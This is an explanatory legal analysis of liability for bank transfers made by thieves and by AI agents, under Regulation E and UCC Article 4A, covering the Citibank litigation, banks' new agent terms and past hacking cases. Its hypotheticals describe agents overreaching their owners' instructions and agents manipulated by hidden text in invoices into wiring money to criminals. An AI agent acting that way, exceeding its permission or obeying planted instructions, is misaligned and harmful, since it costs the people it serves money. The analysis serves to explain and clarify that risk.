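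Citibank also points out that in 2010 Congress extended some of the Act's protections to consumers' transfers abroad. Congress would have had less reason to do so if the Act already covered consumer wires. Several federal agencies had also told banks for decades that Article 4A governs these wires.

Another dispute is over money that thieves move between a victim's own accounts before wiring it out. Oetken held that these internal transfers can be unauthorized under the Act even apart from the wire. Citibank replies that the customer loses nothing, because the money is still theirs, and even benefits when it reaches the second account. That seems like little benefit if the thief moved the money only to steal it more easily. If the internal transfers count as unauthorized, a customer might have a claim under Regulation E even if the court decides that the Act excludes the whole wire.

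Federal district courts in South Carolina and Colorado followed Oetken's reasoning in 2025, but one in California rejected it in March 2026. Adams and Reese also cite two federal appeals courts that had earlier treated wires as outside the Act, although neither considered New York's argument about separate parts.

The federal government has changed its position too. In 2024 the CFPB filed a brief supporting New York, which is summarized on its page on *New York v. Citibank, N.A*. In March 2025, under a new administration, it asked to withdraw the brief, calling it "an unsuitable method of advancing a novel and significant interpretation" of the Act, as DLA Piper's *Mitigating risks for banks, fintech companies, and payment processors* (2025) reports. That is more a criticism of how the CFPB advanced the interpretation than evidence that the interpretation is wrong.

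In September 2025, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, agreed to hear Citibank's appeal (Orrick, *Second Circuit to review whether EFTA covers online wire transfers*, 2025). The American Bankers Association and other groups urged it to side with Citibank (ABA Banking Journal, *ABA files amicus brief urging Second Circuit to reject EFTA expansion*, 2025). At oral argument on April 6, 2026, the judges "seemed responsive" to Citibank's case, according to Perera (*Citi Tells 2nd Circ. EFTA Exempts Wire Transfers 'End-To-End'*, 2026), though judges' questions are only a rough guide to how they will rule.

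The Second Circuit hadn't ruled by early May, when the law firm Cozen O'Connor expected a decision later in the year (*Second Circuit Decision Pending on Whether Reg E Applies*, 2026). No ruling appears to have been reported by early December. Even a clear decision wouldn't settle the question for courts in other parts of the country.

Suppose a thief wires $76,500 out of a consumer's account, about the average loss in the takeover complaints the FBI received in 2025, and the consumer calls the bank the next day. The consumer would lose $50 if New York is right. If Citibank is right, Article 4A applies, and the consumer could lose the whole amount if the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure (an agreed method for checking that payment orders are genuine).

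Citibank's terms describe such a procedure. If someone signs in with the right credentials and supplies any code the bank asks for, Citibank treats the order as authorized, whoever is using the account. The customer agrees that this procedure is commercially reasonable, though a court might disagree. A thief like Jason, who had Mona's password and received her text messages, could pass this kind of check.

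## Does Regulation E protect a consumer whose own agent moved the money?

Regulation E probably does not protect the consumer in most cases. A consumer who shares a bank password with an AI agent may be liable for every payment the agent makes until the consumer tells the bank to stop the agent. The consumer has a better claim if an outsider manipulated the agent, and perhaps if the agent was using a token with limits that the bank could see.

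### The furnished-access exception

Regulation E caps what a consumer can lose to unauthorized transfers, usually at $50 or $500. The caps don't cover a transfer by someone to whom the consumer gave the access device, unless the consumer has told the bank that transfers by that person are "no longer authorized."

The official commentary applies this exception to family members and coworkers. If a consumer gives one of them an access device and permission to make transfers, the consumer is "fully liable" for transfers that exceed the permission until the consumer notifies the bank. Suppose a woman gives her nephew her debit card and PIN to withdraw $100 for groceries, and he withdraws $600. She can ask him for the other $500, but the bank doesn't owe it to her.

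This makes sense for the nephew. The bank couldn't have known about the $100 limit, while his aunt chose him and can take the card back. An agent's owner also chose the agent, but has less information to judge it by, since the provider can replace the model behind it overnight.

In the running example, $2,000 leaves the account on Tuesday and $1,500 on Thursday, and the owner calls the bank on Friday. If the exception applies, the owner bears the whole $3,500 loss, compared with at most $500 after a stolen login. The call still protects the $1,000 that leaves on Saturday. The table shows how the owner's share changes with the day of the call.

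| When the owner tells the bank | Most the owner owes after a stolen login | What the owner owes if the exception applies |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, before any money leaves | $0 | $0 |
| Wednesday | $50 | $2,000 |
| Friday | $500 | $3,500 |
| The following Monday | $500 | $4,500 |

Telling the bank that a payee looks unfamiliar may not count as notice that the agent has lost its permission, so an owner who calls should name the agent and say that it is no longer allowed to make transfers. Switching the agent off at its provider isn't enough, because if a leftover token or scheduled task then moves more money, the bank can say that nobody told it the permission had ended.

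### Who makes an overreaching agent's payments?

The exception covers access that a consumer gives to a "person," which Regulation E defines as a natural person or an organization, such as a corporation or partnership. Software is neither, so an owner could argue that they didn't give the password to a person and the exception doesn't apply.

The argument that an agent isn't a person can backfire. A transfer is unauthorized only if a person other than the consumer initiated it. If the agent isn't a person, someone else must have initiated the transfer, most obviously the consumer or the agent provider.

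A bank would probably say that the owner made the transfers, using software as a tool. The official comments to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a law on electronic contracts that nearly every state has adopted, support this view. They describe an automated program as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. On this reading, the agent's transfers were never unauthorized, and the owner might lose even Saturday's $1,000, because the rule about notifying the bank protects consumers only from transfers by someone else. The owner would have to argue instead that the bank ignored a clear instruction to block the login.

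The other possibility is that the provider made the transfer through its software. A company counts as a person, so this fits the definition better. But the owner furnished the password to that company, so the exception applies again. The owner would bear the $3,500 loss and be protected from Friday onward. This reading doesn't work if the agent runs entirely on the owner's computer and no company receives the password.

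Lawyers haven't even settled whether software can be an agent in the legal sense. At a 2025 Consumer Bankers Association symposium, some participants debated whether agency law applies to nonhuman agents at all. The association's white paper leaves the question open, noting that the standard definition assumes an agent can understand duties such as loyalty and care.

How the law classifies an overreaching agent changes the legal reasoning more than the result. The owner bears the loss from the payments made before Friday whether the law treats the agent as a person, the owner's tool or part of the provider, and only Saturday's payment is really in doubt.

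An owner might have a stronger claim if they gave the agent the password only to check balances, because the commentary's example involves someone who exceeded their permission to make transfers, while this agent had no permission to make any. But the exception depends on who received the access device, not on what the consumer told them to do with it, so the bank would still have the easier argument.

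Even without the exception, some overreach by an agent would not count as an unauthorized transfer, because the definition covers only transfers that give the consumer no benefit. A consumer arguably benefits when an agent moves savings to a better account in the consumer's name. The same is arguably true when an agent buys an unwanted swimsuit, at least if the consumer keeps it.

A bank might argue that an agent's owner benefits from the time the agent saves. By analogy, it could point to a 2001 Connecticut credit card case, cited by the Consumer Bankers Association, in which the cardholder received $25 a month for letting someone else be a secondary user. The court held that he couldn't claim unauthorized use, even if a third person had made the charges, because he had benefited from the arrangement. The argument seems weak under Regulation E, where the test is whether the consumer benefited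 from the transfer itself.

### Is a manipulated agent like a tricked consumer?

If hidden text in an invoice makes an agent send its owner's money to a criminal, the owner could point to Regulation E's official comment on fraud, which protects a consumer who was tricked into giving someone his password.

But the criminal behind the invoice never obtained the password. The owner had willingly given it to the agent. The owner therefore has to show that the criminal initiated the transfer by controlling the agent. If a court accepts that, the owner doesn't need the comment on fraud, because the criminal had no authority and the owner furnished the criminal with nothing.

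If a thief infects a laptop with malware that makes the owner's browser send a payment, we would naturally say that the thief initiated the payment, not the browser. But if a scammer phones the nephew and persuades him to transfer his aunt's money, the nephew initiated the payment, and under the commentary his aunt would probably bear the loss.

A manipulated agent resembles the nephew in that it reads a false message and acts on it, and the browser in that it isn't a person. The argument that software can't be a person does little for the owner of an overreaching agent, but it helps the owner of a manipulated one, because a criminal wanted the payment and caused it.

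The bank's best reply is that the owner shouldn't be better off for having delegated the task. If the owner had personally paid a false invoice, it would have been an authorized push payment scam, and Regulation E wouldn't have required a refund. The owner could answer that a person reading the invoice wouldn't have seen the hidden text. That answer is less persuasive if the invoice showed the wrong account number, since the owner might have fallen for it too.

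The outcome could also depend on whether the hidden text makes the agent reveal the password or send the money itself. If the agent reveals the password and the criminal then logs in and sends the money, the criminal clearly initiated the transfer, so it would be unauthorized, as in the CFPB's example of the hacked employer. If the agent sends the money itself, the owner's claim is weaker. For the same theft, the owner in the running example might owe $500 in the first situation and $3,500 in the second.

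Proving any of this may be hard. The bank must show that a transfer was authorized, but an owner who explains that their agent had the password gives the bank much of the evidence it needs. The owner or the provider holds the evidence of manipulation, which is in the invoice and the agent's activity log. An owner might also be tempted to omit the agent and report an ordinary theft, since that could reduce their share of the loss from $3,500 to $500. If the owner knew that the agent had made the payments, this would be first-party fraud, but a bank that can't tell agents from customers would struggle to prove it.

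The case is different if an outsider takes control of a bank's own chatbot through a payment reference, which Positive Security's researchers showed might be possible. The customer would not have furnished an access device to anyone, so the outsider's transfers would probably be unauthorized under Regulation E.

### When the agent pays the wrong plumber

Regulation E gives consumers a separate right to have their bank correct an "incorrect" transfer. This right doesn't depend on who had the password, so it might seem ideal for a consumer whose agent was told to pay one plumber and paid another.

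The right is hard to apply to the plumber case because the bank received an order to pay a particular account and carried it out exactly. The mistake happened earlier, between the owner and the agent. The right clearly applies if a customer orders a payment of $200 and the bank sends $2,000. CFPB examiners have also applied it to some payments that went astray because a payment network had outdated details for the recipient's phone number or email address.

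The owner would then have to argue that the payment was unauthorized because the agent had no permission to pay that plumber. But the exception covers honest mistakes as well as deliberate overreach, so the owner would probably lose the $200 unless the plumber returned it or the bank could reverse the payment.

The owner would have a much better claim if the agent belonged to the bank. An instruction to the bank's agent is an instruction to the bank, so if the owner asked for the right plumber and the bank's software chose the wrong one, the transfer would be incorrect in the ordinary sense. The same misunderstanding could therefore cost the owner $200 if an outside agent made it, but nothing if the bank's agent did.

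### Does a limited token change the answer?

The exception is easiest to apply to a shared password, which lets the agent do everything the owner can. It is less clear how it applies to a token with a spending limit.

Suppose the token allows payments of up to $500 to four approved billers, but a software fault causes the bank to let through a $2,000 payment to someone else. The owner can reasonably argue that they furnished access only within those limits, because the bank knew the limits and was supposed to enforce them. The nephew's aunt couldn't make this argument because she told only her nephew about the $100 limit.

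A limit that the owner gives only to the agent probably doesn't protect the owner. If the token allows payments of $2,000 to anyone, and the owner tells the agent to pay only household bills, the owner would probably bear the loss from a $2,000 payment for something else, because the bank is in the same position as it was with the nephew.

*Ognibene v. Citibank*, a 1981 case in a New York City court, gives some support for looking closely at what the consumer handed over. A stranger at a cash machine watched a customer enter his PIN, then borrowed the customer's card, supposedly to test the machine next to it, and withdrew $400. The court held that the customer hadn't furnished the access device, because he had lent the card but never given the stranger his PIN.

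An owner who gave an agent their password, but not the one-time codes needed for a transfer, could try the same reasoning if the agent found a code in their email. The bank would answer that an owner who also gave the agent access to the email account had furnished both the password and the code. The case is also a limited precedent because it came from a local trial court and involved a trick.

A token might not be an access device. Regulation E defines an access device as a means of access that the *consumer* can use to start transfers, and only the agent can use a token issued to the agent. If a court accepted this literal reading, neither the exception nor the $50 and $500 tiers would apply, and the owner could owe nothing for unauthorized transfers reported within 60 days of the statement. A bank would reply that the consumer does use the token, through the agent. The owner would still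 have to show that a person other than the consumer made the transfer.

### When the agent provider has duties of its own

Section 1005.14 of Regulation E applies to companies that help consumers make transfers from accounts held elsewhere. Such a company must follow all of the regulation's requirements if it issues an access device that the consumer can use to reach the account and has no agreement with the bank about that access. The bank then has far fewer duties, but it must still list the transfers on its statements and give the company the information needed to investigate a dispute.

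The official commentary gives the example of a company that issues consumers a code for ordering transfers by phone and carries out those transfers through the ACH network from the consumer's account at another institution. An agent provider could do much the same if it gives users a login, lets them order payments in a chat window, and collects the money through ACH without an agreement with the bank. The CFPB has taken a similar view of some payment apps, treating a mobile wallet as an access device.

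Many agents wouldn't meet these conditions. An assistant that can only read balances doesn't make transfers. An agent that logs in with the owner's bank password is using an access device that the bank issued, so the agent's provider could say that it didn't issue one. The owner might answer that the login to the agent is itself an access device, because typing "pay the electric bill" into the agent moves money. That argument is plausible, but a provider would surely contest it.

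The section could help most with mistakes. If the provider is subject to the regulation, the owner's instruction to the agent is an instruction to the provider. Paying the wrong plumber would then be an incorrect transfer by the provider, which would have to investigate and correct it. Under the commentary, consumers also aren't liable for erroneous or fraudulent transfers by a financial institution's employee. Software isn't an employee, but it would be strange if a company could avoid this rule by replacing its employees with software.

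A provider that signs an agreement with the bank falls outside this section of Regulation E, and the bank keeps its usual duties. A consumer may therefore have a claim under the section against a provider that connected without such an agreement, but not against one that had one. This isn't a reason to prefer unapproved agents, since the bank's agreement with a provider may include protections and the bank can more easily cut off an approved agent's access.

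If the section doesn't apply, the owner has to rely on general law. Goodwin considers disputes between users and providers unresolved and expects them to depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. The firm gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight with a one-hour layover, during which the passenger must clear customs and recheck bags. The ticket satisfies every instruction, but the user could say the instructions implied a connection that a person could actually make.

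Participants in the bankers' symposium doubted that many consumers would pursue small claims against providers. Legal fees could exceed the loss, and most online services have arbitration clauses that prevent customers from suing as a group.

### How settled is the law?

Goodwin regards the question between the user and the bank as "largely settled." In its view, Regulation E presumes that a transfer is authorized if the consumer gave credentials to an agent, even if the agent did something the consumer never intended. The main exceptions are cases where the bank had received notice or had breached its own security procedures.

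The Consumer Bankers Association is more cautious. Its white paper says the limits on consumers' liability "may not apply" to agents, and that the exception's application to them is "unclear, at best." It asks whether giving an agent access counts as furnishing an access device, and what happens if someone compromises the agent. The association represents banks, which would save money if Goodwin were right, so its doubts are somewhat more credible. It also has reason to worry, because banks may have to reimburse customers in many disputes that the exception doesn't cover.

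The National Consumer Law Center (2026), an advocacy group, argued from a different principle, that consumer protection law "plainly applies regardless of whether a company uses AI." In the same August 2026 letter to Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, the group urged the committee to watch closely how the law applies to AI agents, make sure consumers remain protected, and reject any special immunity for industry.

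This principle is sound when a bank uses AI to deny a loan, but it doesn't settle who pays when a consumer's own agent empties an account. Regulation E applies to the account, but it also contains the exception.

Goodwin's view is convincing when a consumer shares a password with an agent that overreaches or makes a mistake, because the comment about family members and coworkers closely fits those cases. Goodwin is too confident about manipulated agents, whose owners can argue that an outsider made the transfer, and about tokens whose limits the bank could see. The word "presumes" is also a little misleading, because the bank has to show that the exception applies. Once it has, the consumer can't win just by proving that the agent disobeyed.

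Courts may have to decide these points soon. Financial services lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

### Would a credit card be safer?

Credit card purchases fall under a different rule, Regulation Z, which caps a consumer's liability for unauthorized use at $50. But the cap doesn't apply if the person using the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority." Apparent authority can exist when the cardholder's conduct makes it reasonable for others to believe someone has permission. Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that goes beyond its instructions, while the Consumer Bankers Association again says the answer is unclear.

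Cardholders, unlike bank account holders, can also dispute a charge for goods that they didn't accept or that the merchant didn't deliver as agreed. The woman whose agent bought a swimsuit could refuse to accept it and dispute the charge without proving anything about the agent's authority. Goodwin warns that consumers who merely dislike an agent's choice may misuse this right, and the merchant usually bears the cost.

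Visa and Mastercard promise zero liability for unauthorized purchases, but that doesn't settle the dispute over whether an agent's purchase was unauthorized. Consumers could be worse off with cryptocurrency payments, since it's uncertain whether Regulation E covers those payments at all.

### What the banks' new terms say

Several large banks rewrote their online terms in November 2026 to make customers responsible for outside agents. Citi (2026) added a section to its online user agreement warning customers not to use such agents. If a customer gives an agent their credentials anyway, Citi will treat whatever the agent does as "authorized by You." The customer is also responsible for the agent's errors and unintended actions, and for anything it does beyond the authority the customer gave it, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law."

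Much of Citi's section doesn't conflict with the federal ban on waiving consumers' rights, because the furnished-access exception already makes the consumer liable for most payments by an overreaching or mistaken agent. But some of the section seems to go further than the law allows.

Under one sentence in Citi's terms, if a customer gives credentials to an agent and someone then shares or leaks them, Citi will consider anything done with them authorized, whoever did it. Citi probably can't enforce this sentence for transfers that Regulation E covers. If a criminal hacks the agent provider, steals the password and logs in, the consumer never furnished the password to the criminal, so the criminal's transfers would be unauthorized under the CFPB's reasoning about the hacked employer.

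Citi also disclaims any obligation to investigate whether an agent's actions were valid. But if a consumer reports an unauthorized transfer in time, Regulation E requires the bank to investigate. The investigation may confirm that the exception applies, but Citi can't skip it by contract. The agreement also makes the bank's records conclusive unless there is "substantial evidence to the contrary," but the law puts the burden of proof on the bank, and Citi can't change that by contract either.

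The section doesn't say that the customer's responsibility ends when they tell Citi to stop accepting the agent's orders. Under Regulation E, a consumer's responsibility must end then, so Citi couldn't use the section to charge a consumer for the $1,000 the agent moved on Saturday if the consumer had given clear notice on Friday. The section doesn't apply to AI tools that Citi provides.

Wells Fargo changed its terms on November 24. The bank's summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), says requests through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you." The bank also reserves the right to block some tools. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes stronger wording from the agreement, under which the bank can treat an agent's transactions as "initiated and authorized directly by you" without checking them first.

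The word "initiated" could matter a great deal because a transfer the consumer initiated isn't unauthorized, whether or not the consumer furnished an access device. The consumer could then lose the protection that comes from notifying the bank. A court would probably not let the bank reach that result through a contract term if the law would otherwise treat the transfer as initiated by someone else. Agreeing to such a term also doesn't give the agent actual authority, which depends on what the consumer told the agent.

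Wells Fargo already had a similar rule for people. The May 2026 version of its *Online Access Agreement* makes customers responsible for all transactions by people they appoint to use their accounts, including transactions "you did not want or intend." That responsibility ends once the customer has told the bank and the bank has had a "reasonable opportunity to act." Regulation E's exception has no such grace period. If a bank applied this term to an agent and argued that one day wasn't enough time to stop Saturday's payment, the consumer could reply that the exception ended with Friday's call. The term doesn't apply where a law or regulation provides otherwise.

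PNC and Citizens also changed their terms, as 송 reported in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (2026). Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, notes that large US banks are tightening these rules while building their own AI assistants. This could steer customers toward the banks' assistants, especially if the new terms cover only outside agents.

Even terms that a court wouldn't enforce can cost consumers money. A customer who reads that everything an agent does is "authorized by You" may not dispute a transfer, or may accept a rejection that cites the agreement. News coverage could have the same effect. *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) reported the banks' warning that customers could be financially responsible for agents' mistakes. That warning is accurate for many mistakes, but it may not apply to a customer whose password leaked from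 a provider.

### How regulators have responded

PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported in December that regulators were examining banks' liability policies for agents, including whether they are unfair. Regulators could object to a misleading term in these policies even if the exception would make the customer pay anyway, because federal law separately prohibits unfair and deceptive practices by banks.

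Federal regulators had mostly stayed away from the subject until then. In January 2026 the Consumer Bankers Association noted that they had issued no specific guidance on payments by agents, and it thought immediate changes were unlikely. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that the federal banking agencies then spent the year excluding AI agents from their guidance. State attorneys general have asked Congress to take the opposite approach.

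## What happens when the account belongs to a firm?

A firm can lose everything a thief takes from its bank account, even if it calls the bank within the hour. Regulation E's $50 and $500 liability limits don't apply to business accounts, even a self-employed plumber's.

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs most payments that a firm orders its bank to send, including wires and outgoing ACH payments, but not card purchases. Its official comments, reprinted in the South Carolina Senate's *Journal of the Senate* (1995), call Article 4A and the federal law behind Regulation E "mutually exclusive." Article 4A does not apply to a transfer if the federal law covers any part of it.

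The drafters wrote Article 4A in 1989 with much larger payments than a household's in mind. Businesses and banks were then wiring more than $1 trillion a day, according to a federal appeals court ruling, *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank* (8th Cir. 2014). The drafters wanted precise rules that would let each side predict its risks and insure against them.

### How Article 4A assigns the loss

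The bank starts out with the loss from an unauthorized payment. It can move the loss to the firm in either of two ways, and the firm may then be able to move it back:

1. Did the firm authorize the order? If it did, or if agency law binds it to the order anyway, the firm bears the loss (section 4A-202(a)).
2. If not, did the bank check the order properly? The firm still bears the loss if the two had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure. The bank must prove that it acted in good faith and followed both the procedure and any written limits the firm had set (section 4A-202(b)).
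3. If the bank proves this, can the firm show that the breach didn't come from its own side? The bank bears the loss if the firm proves two things about whoever caused the order, directly or indirectly. The firm had never entrusted that person with payments, and the person didn't get in through the firm's payment systems or through information from a source the firm controlled (section 4A-203).

If the loss falls on the bank, the bank must refund the payment with interest (section 4A-204). A contract can make the bank bear more of the loss than these rules require, but not less.

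Step 1 involves two kinds of authority. Actual authority comes from what the firm tells its agent, while apparent authority comes from what the firm leads others to believe. Suppose a firm tells its bank that the bookkeeper handles its wires, but doesn't tell the bank that it has told the bookkeeper not to send more than $10,000. A $50,000 wire would exceed the bookkeeper's actual authority, but the bank can argue that the firm gave it good reason to accept the order.

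Silence can also bind a firm. The official comments describe someone who knows that an impostor is claiming to act for them, could easily warn the person being deceived, and doesn't. A firm that sees its agent making strange payments and waits a week to tell the bank could face the same argument.

Agency law works well for a letter signed by a company officer but badly for an order that appears on a screen, because the bank can't tell who sent the order. Most disputes therefore depend on step 2.

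A judge decides whether a security procedure is commercially reasonable. It has to suit the particular bank and customer, but it doesn't have to be the best available. The judge considers the customer's wishes, the size, type and frequency of its usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use. The bank and the firm must have agreed on the procedure, which rules out fraud monitoring that the bank runs on its own initiative. If a firm turns down a reasonable procedure for a riskier one, and agrees in writing to be bound by payment orders that pass the riskier one, the law treats that procedure as reasonable too.

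Step 3 assumes that to defeat a security procedure, a thief needs codes, devices or inside knowledge from either the firm's side or the bank's. Whether or not it was careless, the firm bears the loss unless it can prove that they didn't come from its side. A firm whose employee fell for a very convincing fake email is treated the same as one that wrote its password on a whiteboard.

In the running example, a firm that called its bank on Friday about a stolen login could lose all $3,500 already taken, while a consumer would lose at most $500. The firm could also lose Saturday's $1,000 if its call didn't give the bank a reasonable opportunity to act. But a firm that reports late loses less than a consumer might. If the bank owes it a refund, the firm loses only the interest if it doesn't report the payment within a reasonable time, which is at most 90 days after the bank notifies it. If it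 waits more than a year, it can lose the refund too.

### Three hacked firms

In the three best-known cases, the thieves used a firm employee's login. This gave the firms little chance of winning at step 3, so the disputes were mostly about step 2.

Patco Construction, a small builder in Maine, used online banking mainly for its weekly payroll, which never exceeded about $36,600. Over seven days in May 2009, thieves ordered six payments totaling $588,851 from its account at Ocean Bank, according to the First Circuit's *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (2012). They had an employee's password and the answers to her security questions. The bank blocked or recovered $243,407, leaving Patco short by $345,444.

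Ocean Bank scored the risk of each payment from 0 to 1,000. Patco's payments usually scored between 10 and 214. The first theft scored 790, partly because it was unusually large and came from an unknown device, but nobody at the bank was looking at the scores. A high score only made the customer answer security questions. Since 2008 the bank had asked those questions for every payment over $1, so malware on a customer's computer had frequent chances to record the answers.

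The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that these failures together made the bank's procedure commercially unreasonable, even though Patco's agreement with the bank stated that using the password authenticated every transaction. Patco won only in part, because the court left open what duties a firm has when its bank's security is inadequate. The court sent the case back to the trial court and suggested that the two sides consider settling. Patco had also damaged its own evidence when a virus scan after the theft deleted a key needed to find out what the malware could have captured.

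Choice Escrow, a Missouri company that held money for real estate buyers, lost its case. In March 2010, a thief used a virus to steal an employee's login, imitate the employee's computer and wire $440,000 to Cyprus. Choice's bank, BancorpSouth, had offered four protections: passwords, software that recognized customers' computers, daily limits on wires, and dual control, under which a second employee must approve each payment. Choice had turned down the daily limits and signed a waiver declining dual control. Four months before the theft, it asked the bank about limiting foreign wires. The bank couldn't block only foreign wires and recommended dual control, but Choice declined again because one employee was often alone in the office.

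When the Eighth Circuit judged the procedure, it counted all four protections, including the two Choice had declined. It rejected Choice's argument that a person at the bank had to review every payment for irregularities. It also revived the bank's claim for legal fees, so Choice risked losing more than the $440,000.

The banks' conduct helps reconcile these two rulings. Ocean Bank had weakened its security questions and ignored warnings it already had, while BancorpSouth had offered, more than once, a protection that would probably have stopped the theft.

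Experi-Metal, a custom metals shop in Michigan, won its case against Comerica Bank even though the bank had followed a reasonable security procedure. On January 22, 2009, a criminal used a phishing attack to wire more than $1.9 million out of the shop's accounts, according to the Eastern District of Michigan in *Experi-Metal, Inc. v. Comerica Bank*. Comerica used secure tokens, which generate changing login codes (Pfotenhauer, *Experi-Metal, Inc. v. Comerica Bank*). KrebsOnSecurity (2011) reported that the court accepted this procedure as reasonable because Experi-Metal had agreed in its contract that it was.

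After a six-day trial, the judge found that Comerica had followed the procedure and that the employee whose details the criminal used had authority to send wires. But the bank also had to prove good faith, which includes "reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing" (*Bank ACH Fraud Victims Get Mixed Rulings*, Eric Goldman's blog). Comerica had processed almost 100 wires within a few hours. According to KrebsOnSecurity, the judge thought a bank dealing fairly with its customer would have caught the fraud sooner. Comerica therefore had to bear the unrecovered $561,399 (Dickinson Bradshaw, *Phishing for answers*, 2011).

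The good faith requirement lets a court consider the pattern of payments even when each one passed the bank's checks. That could help a firm whose agent sends dozens of wires overnight, but it would help less if the agent made one ordinary-looking payment to the wrong account.

A firm can't avoid Article 4A by suing its bank for negligence. The First Circuit dismissed Patco's negligence claim because Article 4A already sets the standard of care, but it let Patco pursue claims for breach of contract and breach of fiduciary duty. Most business banking agreements require arbitration, according to Dilendorf's *Business Account Takeover*, a page by a law firm that represents takeover victims. In arbitration, a firm usually has less access to the bank's records, but it can still get important evidence, such as login records and fraud alerts.

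### When an outsider manipulates the firm's agent

Suppose an online shop gives an AI agent its own login at the bank and tells it to pay invoices from existing suppliers. A criminal sends an invoice that looks like a supplier's but contains hidden text, and the agent wires $40,000 to the criminal's account.

The bank would first argue that the shop authorized the payment. Criminals already trick employees into making similar payments through business email compromise, which led to 24,768 complaints and more than $3 billion in reported US losses in 2025. If a clerk whose job is to pay invoices pays a fake one, the payment is usually authorized, and the firm bears the loss.

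The shop could reply that it authorized payments to suppliers, not to criminals. An official comment reprinted by the South Carolina Senate offers some support for this. The comment discusses how soon a firm should discover an unauthorized order, and one of its examples is a payment that the firm authorized but someone fraudulently altered by changing the recipient's name. That example fits best when the change comes after the firm has approved the payment, but the shop's agent itself approved the criminal's account number.

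If the shop wins on authority, the bank will rely on its security procedure, which worked as designed because the agent used the right login and codes. The shop's best answer depends on what the bank knew, since a court has to consider the customer's circumstances known to the bank. If the bank knew that software was entering the codes, it should perhaps have realized that they no longer showed that a person wanted the payment. It would have no reason to realize this if it thought an employee was logging in.

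The firm's case usually fails at step 3. The shop never entrusted the criminal with anything, but the test also covers anyone who gained access to the firm's payment systems by any means. A criminal who can make the agent send a wire has arguably gained that access through the agent.

The shop could object that the criminal never broke into anything and only sent an invoice, as any supplier might. This argument is reasonable, since the official comments describe thieves who obtain codes and devices, and this criminal needed neither. But the shop also has to prove that nobody it had entrusted with payments caused this one, even indirectly, and somebody at the shop gave the agent its login.

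A criminal could instead hack the AI agent's provider and take the shop's bank password from the provider's servers. A consumer would then have a strong claim for a refund, but a firm might not, because the official comments treat information that a thief obtains from a firm's legal agent like information obtained from the firm itself. The result could depend on whether the provider counts as the firm's legal agent or just as a software vendor.

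### When the agent overreaches

Now suppose nobody manipulates the agent, but it finds a new supplier with a discount for early payment and wires that supplier $40,000. The shop had told the agent to use existing suppliers, so it had no actual authority for the payment. But if the shop had registered the agent with the bank as a user who could send wires, and the bank knew of no other limit, the bank could claim the agent had apparent authority.

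If the payment settled a real debt, the shop may not get a refund even when whoever made the payment lacked apparent authority. The official comments cite *Gatoil v. Forest Hill State Bank*, a 1986 Maryland case in which a member of a joint venture paid one of the venture's real debts without permission. The court refused to make the bank restore the money because the venture hadn't lost anything.

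The bank's security procedure would work as well here as in the manipulation case, but step 3 would be even harder for the shop because the agent's job was to pay suppliers, which is close to the textbook meaning of being entrusted with payments. The test also applies to anyone the firm entrusted "at any time," so taking the agent off the job may not help if the shop forgets to revoke the agent's credentials.

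The shop's best remaining argument is that the test covers only a person, and software isn't one. The definition of "person" in the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Commercial Code Amendments (2022)* lists individuals, corporations, partnerships, governments and "any other legal or commercial entity." An AI agent is none of these. The shop could say that if no person caused the payment, then no person it had entrusted caused it, so the bank must bear the loss.

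The bank could answer that people did cause the payment, at least indirectly, because an employee chose the agent, gave it a login and set its task. If the provider is a company, it is also a legal person. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California let a claim proceed on the theory that a company supplying AI screening tools had acted as the employer's agent. That ruling was only preliminary and didn't concern payments, but a bank could use the same idea to argue that the shop had entrusted its payments to the provider.

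As under Regulation E, the argument that software isn't a person can backfire. If the agent is only a tool, its order is the shop's own, and the bank wins at step 1. To get a refund, the shop must argue that the agent is separate enough to send an unauthorized order, but not separate enough to count as someone the shop entrusted with payments.

A court would probably reject this position. The official comments make the firm responsible for supervising its employees and protecting its security information. If the shop were right, a firm could escape that responsibility by replacing its bookkeeper with software. The shop would have a better case if the bank had supplied the agent, because the shop could then trace the failure to the bank.

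### When the agent makes a mistake

A separate section, 4A-205, covers orders that name the wrong recipient, state too large an amount or accidentally repeat an earlier payment. The firm normally has to pay for its own mistake and try to get the money back from the recipient. The official comments give the example of a sender who means to wire $1,000 but orders $1,000,000.

The loss shifts from the firm to the bank only if they had agreed on a procedure for catching errors, the firm followed it, and the bank would have caught the error by following it too. For example, they might agree that the bank must get special confirmation before paying an account the firm doesn't normally pay. If the firm's agent then picked the wrong plumber and the bank skipped the confirmation, the bank would have to bear the loss and try to recover the money from the plumber. If the bank asked and the agent confirmed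 its own mistake, the firm would still bear the loss.

Late reporting can cost a firm more here than after an unauthorized payment. If the firm doesn't take ordinary care to find the error and report it within a reasonable time, again at most 90 days, it owes the bank any loss the delay caused, up to the amount of the order.

### Is the firm bound by what its agent bought?

A refund from the bank wouldn't necessarily free the shop from its deal with the new supplier. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, programs can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed their actions. The federal E-SIGN Act similarly prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the party it would bind. Both laws mostly leave payment orders to Article 4A, so they matter for the purchase rather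 than the wire.

Neither law settles when an overreaching agent's action is attributable to the firm. The supplier could argue that the agent was the shop's tool, or that the shop gave it apparent authority by letting it negotiate and pay. The shop would have a better defense if it had told suppliers what the agent was allowed to buy.

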